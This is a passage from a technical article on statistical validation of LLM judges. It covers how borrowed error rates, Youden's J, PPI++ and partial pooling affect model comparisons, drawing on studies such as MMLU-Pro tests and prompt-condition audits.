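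A developer could try to fix PPI++ by assuming that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Fiedler shows that λ must then equal 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction. In the example, 0.70 + (0.625 − 0.66)/0.8 gives 65.6%, the same wrong answer as before.

### Gemma against Qwen

Fiedler tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right option. The answer key provided the reference labels, so the models' true accuracies were known.

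A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. For shared calibration, Fiedler used labels only for Qwen's answers and applied the resulting error rates to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with an existing one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in points, so a negative number means Qwen appeared to be ahead.

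| Subject and judge | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True lead | Raw scores | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

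In biology, both judges favoured Qwen although Gemma was more accurate. Shared calibration left the gap pointing in the wrong direction and roughly doubled or tripled the error. The shared estimates almost exactly match the formula's predictions. For Mistral Large, dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, which excluded the correct conclusion that Gemma was better.

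Most of the difference between the models was in sensitivity. Both judges accepted about 75% of Gemma's right answers in biology, compared with 98% or 99% of Qwen's. They were also poor at rejecting wrong answers from either model. The 95% interval for Mistral Large's J on Gemma included zero, so that judge may have been no better than guessing.

Applying a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each model removed the false confidence but did not help in choosing between them. With Mistral Large, the estimated gap was −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. The correction divides by J, and when J is 0.09, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an 11-point error in the corrected score.

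PPI++ put Gemma ahead in biology, but by about three times the true margin. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimates, and both of the narrower intervals excluded the true lead. The cause is probably an uneven split of the questions. With such a weak judge, PPI++ depends mainly on the labels, and it estimated Gemma's accuracy at about 81%, when the true figure on the test questions was 77%. Such errors should average out over many random splits. The agreement between the two judges' estimates is weak support for them, because both rely heavily on the same reference labels.

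### What J can and can't warn about

Fiedler recommends estimating J on each model, and the difference in J between the two models, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, both checks clearly indicated a problem, since J was low for Gemma and the interval for the difference excluded zero with either judge.

In maths, the same checks looked acceptable. J was moderate or better on both models, and the intervals for the difference included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, yet shared calibration put Qwen ahead by 5.7 or 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. For Mistral Large, the corrected score for Gemma was 7.3 points too low, and the formula for borrowed error rates accounts for 5.4 of those points.

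The error rates may differ even when the interval includes zero. For Mistral Large in maths, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, so the data were compatible with a large difference. A developer who wants to reuse error rates needs an interval narrow enough to rule out differences that would matter. When the gap between models is small, even a small difference in error rates can matter.

J also combines two rates that can change in opposite directions. If the judge's sensitivity were 10 points higher on one model than on another, and its specificity 10 points lower, J would be the same for both. But correcting the first model's score with error rates borrowed from the second would overrate the first by 0.1/J′, or 20 points if J′ were 0.5.

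Fiedler's results for engineering questions come close to this case. Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, and accepted 71% of Gemma's right answers and 65% of Qwen's. These differences partly cancelled in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. But both differences favoured Gemma, and shared calibration put it ahead by 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2. The interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, as did the interval for the difference in sensitivity in maths. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as checking J.

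A judge's errors can also cancel out when two models are compared, which makes a bad judge look good. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were right, and its J was below 0.2 for each model. The raw gap between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6, but only because the judge overrated both by about the same amount.

These examples use two small models and one benchmark, so they can't show how often shared calibration fails elsewhere. Fiedler's simulations support the same explanation under controlled conditions. When J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with labels from both models stayed reliable.

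Developers thus need labels from each model even to check whether sharing calibration is safe, which reduces the amount of labelling that sharing saves. Once they have those labels, PPI++ is usually the better way to use them. Shared calibration is most attractive for a judge whose error rates have been stable across many similar models, though a new model may still differ from them.

### Testing whether a calibration carries over

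Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a direct check. A developer first uses labelled outputs from one system to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected quality. For each new system, the developer labels another 50 to 200 outputs and calculates

average of (reference label − quality predicted from the judge's score)

If the average differs significantly from zero, the calibration doesn't carry over to the new system. The developer then has to recalibrate with labels from that system or not report the system's absolute quality. This average is von Däniken and colleagues' expected deviation with the sign reversed, except that the curve comes from one system instead of a pool of systems.

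Landesberg and Narayan tried the check on answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, using GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 for the reference labels. They fitted the curve to answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on four other systems. It worked for a repeat run of the same model, a version with a different prompt and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for the fourth system, which was told to give confusing, unhelpful answers, and overestimated that system's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

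That failure was large and deliberate, so it doesn't show how well the check detects ordinary bias. The check also detected a smaller error in a separate test on programming tasks, where GPT-4o mini judged its own code and the calibrated scores were 0.065 too high on average. But the reference labels for the Arena answers came from GPT-5, itself a language model, so a pass there doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-5 shares with the judge.

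The number of labels limits what a pass can establish. If the differences between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, 50 labels give a standard error of 2.8 points. The check would then miss a true bias of 5 points more than half the time, compared with about 6% of the time with 200 labels. A system can also pass if the curve overrates its bad answers and underrates its good ones by equal amounts. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separate ranges of scores when this matters.

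Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the Rogan-Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Their method had a typical error of 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 for Rogan-Gladen, and its intervals were about a ninth as wide. One reason is that it uses the judge's full score, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction reduces each score to a yes or a no. J also averaged only about 0.41, so the correction magnified random errors.

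The advantage disappeared when the share of positive labels differed between the calibration and test sets. The first answer in each pair won about half of the test comparisons. When it won 30% or 70% of the calibration comparisons, the new method was off by 14 points, while the Rogan-Gladen correction's bias stayed below 1 point. Wu and Resnick found the same trade-off between predictive and measurement invariance in their simulations.

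### Too few labels

A correction based on very few labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommended items that weren't in a shop's or website's catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each recommended title matched a catalogue entry, and Ravikumar checked its judgements against 201 human labels.

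On MovieLens, a catalogue of films, the judge marked 0.6% to 2.7% of recommendations as outside the catalogue. The Rogan-Gladen correction put three of the four rates below zero, which Ravikumar attributes to having only three labelled examples of films outside the catalogue.

The published figures suggest that the negative rates came from a single error by the judge. They imply that the labelled sample contained 43 film recommendations, 40 of them in the catalogue, and that the judge's only mistake was to reject one of those 40. The correction therefore assumes that the judge wrongly rejects 1/40 = 2.5% of films in the catalogue. Three of the models had raw rates below 2.5%, so subtracting the expected false alarms gave a negative result.

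One mistake in 40 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate from under 0.1% to about 13%, so the sample was far too small to correct rates of 1% or 2%. Labelling more films outside the catalogue would have given a better estimate of how many the judge misses, but the negative rates came from uncertainty about genuine films. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever kind of answer adds more uncertainty.

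Replacing a negative estimate with zero is common, but it can hide the problem. A reader who saw a corrected rate of 0% might conclude that the model never invents films. Ravikumar sensibly kept the raw rates as the main result.

The judge's error rate also depended on the catalogue, at 2% for films, 8% for local businesses and 22% for toys on Amazon. Using a single set of error rates for all three would have been misleading. Correcting the toy results with their own error rates changed the range of invented-item rates across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%. The correction didn't affect the conclusion that invented items were much more common among toys than among films.

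### Which metrics save the most labels

Developers who plan to correct a metric with human labels should choose it differently from those who plan to use it alone. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use prediction-powered inference to estimate the gap in human scores between two translation systems. For each labelled source text, they subtract one system's human score from the other's and do the same with the metric scores. They then use the metric differences on the unlabelled texts to make the estimate more precise.

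If there are many more unlabelled texts than labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is approximately

r²

where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences for that pair of systems. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and one of 0.3 saves only 9%. Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems to get a metric's Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio.

A constant bias towards one system doesn't reduce this saving. If a metric adds 5 points to every translation by system A, all the differences between its scores for A and for the rival system shift by 5 points, and the correlation stays the same. The human labels then remove the bias from the estimated gap. The metric only has to identify the texts on which A does unusually well or badly compared with its rival. Even a metric that consistently gets these the wrong way round can save labels, because a negative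 correlation is as informative as a positive one of the same strength.

This explains why the saving ratio ranked metrics very differently than the usual system-level measures did on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. Its rankings were closer to those of segment-level measures, especially Pairwise Difference Pearson. Ranking systems well by itself does not guarantee that a metric is a good choice for saving labels, and even a metric with a strong bias towards one system may be a good choice.

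When Gao and colleagues used only GEMBA's scores on the same data, without human labels, their 95% intervals for the gap between two systems contained the true value about 30% of the time. Combining the scores with human labels brought the share close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from the labels alone.

Comparing both systems on the same source texts usually saved more labels too. Using different texts for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With few labelled texts, the standard significance test could produce false positives too often, because its estimates of λ and the variance were unreliable. Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test for small samples, although it requires the differences to be distributed symmetrically.

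The saving ratio is an average over pairs of systems, so a metric with a ratio of 0.4 may save far fewer than 40% of the labels for a given pair. Developers can estimate the saving for their own comparison by calculating r² on a first batch of labelled texts before deciding how many more to label.

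## Validating a comparison between two conditions

Many studies report a difference between two conditions instead of a score for one system. For example, researchers might ask a language model about a film that doesn't exist, then either ask it to reconsider or insist that the film is real, and compare how often it invents details after each prompt. The same model answers in both conditions, but the evaluation tool's bias for or against that model cancels out only if the tool makes the same net error under both prompts.

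### The error in a difference

Suppose a scorer marks each response as containing an invented claim or not. In one condition, let p be the true share of responses with such a claim, α the scorer's false-positive rate (one minus specificity) and β its false-negative rate (one minus sensitivity). False positives add α(1 − p) to the measured rate and false negatives remove βp, so the scorer's signed error in that condition is

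b = α(1 − p) − βp

The measured rate is p + b. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

measured difference = (p₁ + b₁) − (p₂ + b₂) = true difference + (b₁ − b₂)

The error in a reported difference is the difference between the scorer's signed errors in the two conditions. A scorer that overstates both rates by 20 points gets the difference exactly right, while one that is 3 points too high in one condition and 3 points too low in the other is off by 6 points.

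A scorer with the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions will still have different signed errors if the true rates differ. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and the true rates are 20% and 60%. In the first condition, false positives add 8 points and false negatives remove 2, for a signed error of +6. In the second, false positives add 4 points and false negatives remove 6, for a signed error of −2. The measured rates are therefore 26% and 58%, a difference of 32 points instead of the true 40.

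Unequal error rates can make two equally good models appear to differ. In the earlier example, the judge shared more errors with one such model than with the other. Although 90% of its verdicts on each model were right, its signed errors of about +2 and −7 points produced a 9-point gap between them.

If the two conditions have equal numbers of cases, the error in the measured difference between them can't exceed twice the scorer's overall error rate. A scorer with 95% accuracy could still get the difference wrong by 10 percentage points if all its mistakes shifted it in the same direction.

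### Differential misclassification

Epidemiologists have studied this problem since at least 1954, when the biostatistician Irwin Bross asked how misclassifying people affects significance tests comparing two groups. For some diseases, doctors' errors are mostly missed cases, but doctors overdiagnose others because similar diseases mimic them.

Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), considered the case where error rates are the same in both groups. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is 0.8 when both error rates are 10%. If researchers also put 10% of people in the wrong group, and the groups were equally large, they would see only 64% of the true difference. Gullen and colleagues found this result somewhat reassuring because such errors can hide a real difference but, apart from chance,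 can't exaggerate it. The errors also can't reverse the difference if every error rate is below 50%.

That reassurance depends on the error rates being equal in both groups, which epidemiologists call nondifferential misclassification. If the rates differ, the misclassification is differential and the bias can go in either direction. *Information bias*, a chapter by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives the example of firefighters, who probably have more medical screening than the general population. Doctors could therefore find more prostate cancer among firefighters even if it were no more common.

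Copeland and colleagues (1977) analysed the bias that misclassification causes in estimates of relative risk. Goldberg had found in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* (1975) that false-positive rates, and especially the gap between the two groups' rates, caused most of the bias. For rare conditions, this follows from the formula for signed error. If 5% of people in each group have a disease, a 2-point gap in false-positive rates shifts the measured difference by 1.9 points, while a 2-point gap in false-negative rates shifts it by only 0.1.

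### Six prompts about things that don't exist

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applied the same reasoning to prompts. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-8B, answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer checked the responses for unsupported claims about these subjects. It used rules where possible and sent ambiguous responses to a language-model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

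The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the scorer's "errors" are disagreements with Mistral. In an audit of 288 responses, eight from each model in each condition, the scorer agreed with Mistral 92.4% of the time and had an F1 of 0.916. The table breaks down the errors, using Crayton's names for the conditions.

| Condition | False positives | False negatives | False-positive rate | Signed error (points) |
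|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 0 of 27 | 33.3% | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 3 of 10 | 2.6% | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 0 of 23 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 1 of 16 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 0 of 20 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 0 of 28 | 5.0% | +2.1 |

The signed errors for Authority and Neutral cancel when one condition is subtracted from the other, so the difference between them is 10.4 points with both the scorer and Mistral. The difference between Spontaneous and Soft cue is 54.2 points with the scorer and 35.4 with Mistral. These results differ by 18.8 points because the signed errors for the two conditions are +14.6 and −4.2.

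These counts are too small to establish that the error rates differ. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate in the Spontaneous condition runs from 17% to 55%. A test of whether all six rates were equal did not reject equality (p = 0.11), and the largest gap between two conditions was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.16). But the test could easily have missed an important difference. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point gap would take about 292 responses per condition with no unsupported claims, and the audit had between 20 and 38. The results show that a high F1 is compatible with large differences between conditions, but they do not establish how large those differences are for this scorer.

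Crayton found a clearer gap with a different scorer, a judge written to detect whether a model had accepted a claim during a conversation. Measured against Mistral's labels, the judge caught 36% of 183 acceptances in a Neutral condition and 69% of 246 in an Existence condition. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Hard cases and representative cases

Crayton also audited 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones, especially those that had gone to the judge or followed a prompt that put pressure on the model. The scorer's F1 in this sample was only 0.669. In the Neutral condition, its precision was 67%, compared with 96% in the balanced audit.

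A hard sample can change the measured accuracy in two ways. It may contain a different share of positive cases, which changes precision and F1 even if the scorer's error rates stay the same. The cases may also be harder to score. Mistral found unsupported claims in 43% of the balanced sample and 31% of the hard one. If the error rates had stayed the same, that change would have lowered F1 from 0.92 to 0.87. Most of the drop in F1 therefore came from the cases being harder to score, with sensitivity falling from 97% to 66%.

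The choice of sample can reverse a comparison. In the balanced audit, Mistral flagged unsupported claims 25 percentage points more often in the Authority condition than in the Existence condition, but in the hard sample it flagged them 5 points less often. Hard cases help show how a scorer fails, but measuring how often it fails requires a sample that represents the cases in the study.

The hard sample also shows why a scorer made of two parts needs extra care. Its F1 was 0.762 on responses that the rules handled alone and 0.545 on those that went to the judge. The judge received the harder responses, so this gap doesn't show that it is worse than the rules. But a prompt that makes more responses ambiguous can change the overall error even if neither part changes. Suppose the signed error is +2 points for the rules and +12 for the judge. If one prompt sends 20% of responses to the judge and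 another sends 60%, the overall signed errors are +4 and +8, and the comparison is off by 4 points.

### Testing the difference on matched cases

The most direct check is to score the same cases in both conditions with the automatic scorer and the reference rater, then compare the two differences. Crayton did this for 300 model-question pairs, 50 per model, under four follow-up prompts. The Neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. Certainty-only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. Confidence also stated that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. Existence × Directness told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly. A second language model, MiniMax M3, also labelled all the responses. The table gives differences in the rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

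| Comparison | Scorer | Mistral | MiniMax | Scorer minus Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only − Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
| Confidence − Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| Confidence − Existence × Directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

A researcher using only the scorer would have reported that expressing confidence in a model makes it invent more. The reference labels don't support that conclusion, though they don't rule out an effect of several points. Each of the other two comparisons had the same direction with both raters.

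The first comparison gives the strongest evidence that the scorer exaggerated the difference, because both raters gave the same smaller figure. For the second, MiniMax's figure is almost as high as the scorer's, so the apparent exaggeration may be partly Mistral's error. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of all labels. If each condition's rate could be wrong by 5 points, only the third comparison's direction would be certain.

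Crayton also tried a Rogan-Gladen correction on the second comparison, using error rates measured separately for each prompt in the balanced audit. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. With only 48 labelled responses per condition, the correction was much less informative than labelling the matched cases directly.

No person labelled any of these responses, and Mistral and MiniMax may share some mistakes, as language-model judges often do.

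### Comparisons with other reference labels

Software tests provide reference labels that don't depend on another language model's opinion. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used them to study comparisons between versions of AI coding agents. Three judges read the agents' proposed fixes for 250 software issues and decided whether each fix worked. Li planned 20 comparisons between an agent and its successor for each judge, or 60 in total.

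Li divides the error in a comparison into two parts:

error = δ − (1 − J) × true difference

J is Youden's J, calculated from both versions' outputs together. The second term is the shrinkage that Gullen and colleagues described, and δ is the remaining error, which arises when the judge's error rates differ between versions. If two versions are almost equally good, there is little true difference to shrink, so δ makes up most of the error. δ was statistically significant in 32 of the 60 comparisons.

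In one case, a new version of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had a solve rate 0.4 points lower than the old one, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4, but two judges' results showed significant improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across the 60 comparisons, the judges found eight improvements that the tests didn't confirm and missed three that the tests detected. Li's simulations predicted about 20 such disagreements, rather than 11, for equally accurate judges with the same error rates on every version. The judges' errors tended to favour the newer version, which probably offset some of the shrinkage and helped them detect real improvements.

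Li also found a reversal among customer-service agents. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when judged by the final state of the database, but 17.8 points higher when judged by GPT-6 Sol. Claude often used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy prohibited. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The database check ignores the rule, so part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success.

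High agreement with human raters doesn't prevent false findings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), six LLM judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The judges' average score had a κ of 0.66 with the human ratings, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement, yet a test on the judges' raw scores showed a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002). On a five-point scale, the judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 and underrated those on another by 0.06. This distorted the difference between the two topics by 0.21, while the largest true difference between any two topics was 0.09.

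In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that even a small bias is statistically detectable when the judge has little random error. Prediction-powered inference with 30 human labels per topic largely solved the problem. Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test reported a difference 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

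### Crayton's protocol and what it costs

Crayton recommends seven steps for each difference that researchers plan to report:

1. Define the comparison before seeing the results, including the two prompts, what counts as a positive response, the models and questions it covers, and how much scorer error is acceptable.
2. Draw a representative sample with the same cases in both conditions, and keep any sample of hard cases separate.
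3. Have two raters label responses without knowing the hypothesis or the scorer's verdicts. Report how often they disagree and how the study handles disagreements.
4. Report the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts for each condition, and for each part of a scorer that combines rules with a judge.
5. Calculate the difference on matched cases from the scorer's labels and from the reference labels, with an interval for the gap between the two results.
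6. Check that the prompts measure the same thing, that the audit measured errors in each condition, that it applies to the cases in the study, and that the comparison holds up on matched cases. Then keep the finding, weaken it, reject it or set it aside.
7. Repeat the validation after changing the prompts, scorer, models, sample or raters.

The sixth step can rule out a comparison even if the labels are accurate. In 100 matched pairs, Mistral's scores for unsupported claims were 15 points higher in the Authority condition than in the Existence condition, with an interval from 6.3 to 24.3. Crayton set this result aside because the Existence prompt allowed hypothetical answers. Correcting the scorer could not fix this problem, because a model that described an imaginary film might just have been following instructions.

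The matched audit took 2,400 ratings because two raters labelled 300 cases under each of four prompts. The balanced audit added another 384. Language models can provide that many ratings cheaply, but people can't. A team comparing two conditions with one rater would need 600 labels for 300 matched cases. In Crayton's data, 300 cases were enough to detect a 7-point distortion, with an interval that extended about 6 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take roughly 2,500 matched cases, or 5,000 labels.

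Combining the labels with a judge's scores may not reduce this cost much. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks for each pair of coding agents, PPI++ made the interval for the difference only about 5% narrower than using the labels alone. Two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, and the judges were poor at identifying the tasks where the versions differed. Crayton suggests starting with enough matched cases to check the direction of the effect, and paying for calibration labels only if the study needs a correction and the error rates are likely to carry over.

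## Choosing contexts and reporting results for them

Evaluators have strong reasons to report a single overall figure. They could divide a validation study into contexts endlessly. Ten yes-or-no features of an answer, such as whether it contains a table, produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of labels in many studies. Labels are expensive, and small groups of them can give alarming results by chance. The model of interest is usually new, so none of its answers have been labeled. A single figure that uses every label is precise, and reporting it prevents a seller from picking the breakdown that flatters its product.

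Researchers can report results by context even when there are many possible contexts, because nobody needs a figure for every one. If half of 1,000 labelled answers contain a table, a researcher can estimate how much a table changes a judge's accuracy with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The same labels can be used to estimate the effect of each of the other nine features. These estimates would miss effects that occur only when certain features are combined, but so would an overall accuracy figure.

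An overall accuracy figure doesn't solve the problem of assessing a new model either, because the labelled answers behind it also come from other models. Developers can label some of the new model's answers as soon as it produces them, and Landesberg and Narayan's check needs only 50 to 200 labelled answers. Sellers will find it harder to pick a flattering breakdown if evaluators name the contexts before seeing the results and publish the verdict on each case. However, the shortage of labels and the false alarms limit how many contexts a study can cover.

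### The cost in labels

Suppose a judge agrees with 900 of 1,000 reference labels. Its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 92%. If the labels are split evenly across 20 contexts, each context has 50. A context where the judge agrees with 45 of them also has 90% accuracy, but its interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The table shows the approximate margin of error for other sample sizes.

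| Labels per context | Margin of error at 90% accuracy (points) | Labels for 20 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 6 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 3 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 20,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity need even more labels, because each is calculated from only some of the labelled answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, 200 labelled answers will include about 20 wrong ones. A judge that rejects 14 of those 20 has a specificity of 70%, with an interval from 48% to 85%. Most developers would therefore do better to concentrate their labels on the one or two contexts that affect their decision than to spread them across 20 contexts.

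Chance also makes contexts look more different than they are. Suppose the judge's true accuracy is 90% in all 20 contexts. With 50 labels in each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 81% and the highest about 97%. An evaluator who flags every context with at least 10 errors has a 39% chance of flagging one or more by mistake. Raising the threshold to 13 errors reduces this to 2%, but the chance of flagging a context whose true accuracy is only 80% also falls, from 56% to 19%.

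It is usually better to keep the lower threshold and treat a flag as a reason to collect more labels. With 20 contexts, the evaluator would wrongly flag about 0.5 on average, so labelling another 100 cases in each flagged context would waste only about 50 labels. The published estimate should come from the new labels alone, because the first 50 in a flagged context may have looked bad partly by chance.

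### Partial pooling

Evaluators can also combine local and global accuracy. This method, called partial pooling, gives more weight to the local figure when it has more labels behind it or when contexts differ more from one another:

estimate = w × local accuracy + (1 − w) × global accuracy

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true accuracy across contexts, and e is the standard error of the local figure.

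Suppose a judge's global accuracy is 90% and its accuracy varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 5 points. In one context, it agrees with 40 of 50 labels, or 80%. The standard error of that figure is 5.7 points, so the local result gets a weight of w = 25/(25 + 32) = 0.44. The estimate is 0.44 × 80 + 0.56 × 90 = 86%, with an interval from about 78% to 93%. With 200 labels instead of 50, 80% agreement would give an estimate of 82%.

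Estimating s requires data on several contexts. If the measured accuracies of 20 contexts have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, and chance alone would produce 4.2, the true spread is about √(6.6² − 4.2²) = 5 points.

Statisticians usually do this with mixed models, which estimate all the contexts and the spread between them together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied such models to the results of 22 language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. NIST was estimating the accuracy of the language models, but a researcher could treat a judge's verdicts in the same way.

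NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Similarly, a judge's accuracy on the systems in a study is distinct from its accuracy on the wider population of similar systems. In the example, the interval from 88% to 92% describes the judge's accuracy on the systems in the study. For a new system of the same kind with no labels, a spread of 5 points between systems implies that the judge's accuracy lies between about 80% and 100%.

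Partial pooling can mislead when the new system differs in kind from those already studied. Suppose the systems in the study all write short answers and the new one writes long arguments, on which the judge is right only 56% of the time. If the judge agrees with 28 of 50 labels, the local interval runs from 42% to 69%. Partial pooling would give an estimate of 79%, because the formula treats much of the shortfall as sampling error. The local result is about four standard deviations below what the pooled contexts would predict, so an evaluator who checked would know not to pool it. With only five or ten labels, the check might not reveal the problem.

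### When a global figure is enough

If a judge's accuracy varies little between contexts, its overall accuracy can be a better estimate of its accuracy in one context than a small sample from that context. The two estimates are about equally good when the spread in accuracy across contexts (s) equals the standard error of the local estimate (e). At 90% accuracy, that happens with about 36 local labels if the spread is 5 percentage points, and with about 900 if it is 1 point.

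When a study reports Cramér's V, developers can use 1/V² to estimate how many labels they need before relying mainly on the local figure rather than the global one. In Deviyani and Diaz's translation data, this is about 850 labels for COMET and 30 for BLEURT, regardless of the metrics' overall accuracy. A developer with 100 labels should therefore rely mainly on the global figure for COMET and the local one for BLEURT. These numbers come from damaged translations and describe a typical system, so they are only a rough guide.

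A global figure is also enough when only the total matters and the user's cases have the same mix as those in the validation study. A company that wants to know how many errors a judge will make across all its traffic doesn't need to know which product they come from. Some decisions don't depend on exact accuracy. In speech recognition, the ranking of metrics was almost the same for every speaker, so a developer could choose between them by global accuracy. If one model beats another by 40 points and the judge's errors could plausibly distort that gap by 10, the model with the higher score is still the better one.

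### Ways to choose contexts

The most useful contexts usually come from the intended use. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives. The same principle works for testing a judge, so a hospital that plans to use one on discharge summaries should test it on discharge summaries from the model it is considering. This gives the hospital the figure it needs, but that figure may be of little use to anyone else, and the hospital will need new labels if its use changes.

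The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), manual checks found invented details and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. Readers would have been unlikely to learn of such failures from an accuracy figure averaged over general conversations.

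Contexts based on known causes of error are easier to reuse. Evaluators can divide answers by length, language, difficulty or whether the model that wrote them is related to the judge. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of short answers and 75% of long ones. Its accuracy would be 85% for a model that writes equal numbers of each, but 77% for one that writes long answers 90% of the time. A developer could predict this without labelling any of the new model's answers, as long as the judge's accuracy on answers of a given length doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

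Grouping similar systems helps when no single one has enough labels. Deviyani and Diaz's results for recommendation algorithms give this approach some support. But a shared maker is a poor sign of similarity, as the opposite biases of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.5 showed. Evaluators should instead compare the systems' outputs, including their quality, style and typical mistakes.

For safety decisions, a judge's accuracy in its worst context may matter more than its average accuracy. Evaluators need fresh labels to confirm the worst result, because the lowest of 20 accuracy figures is low partly by chance. They should also consider how serious the errors are. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an AI agent's failures range from returning results in the wrong format to deleting a company's database. A judge that misses 5% of failures could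 therefore be safe or dangerous to use, depending on which ones it misses.

These divisions won't help much if the judge's errors are random. The Princeton comment contrasts agents that always fail on the same tasks with agents that fail on different tasks in each run, and only the first kind allows targeted fixes. NIST found a similar difference between two sets of benchmark questions on which language models averaged about 83%. When models answered the same question repeatedly, their answers were more consistent on word problems about tables than on formal logic questions, and their accuracy varied more between table questions than between logic questions. Running a judge twice on the same cases shows how many of its verdicts change at random. The errors that persist are most worth tracing to a context.

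A good default is to start with cases from the intended use and divide them by one or two likely causes of error. Evaluators can use partial pooling to draw on data from similar systems. A search for the worst case is justified when one undetected failure could do serious harm.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

A diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the patients being tested. It has long been clear that a positive result is less likely to be correct when a disease is rare. Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the patients, though many researchers treated them as fixed properties of the test. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to this mistake in 1978, and the variation is now known as the spectrum effect.

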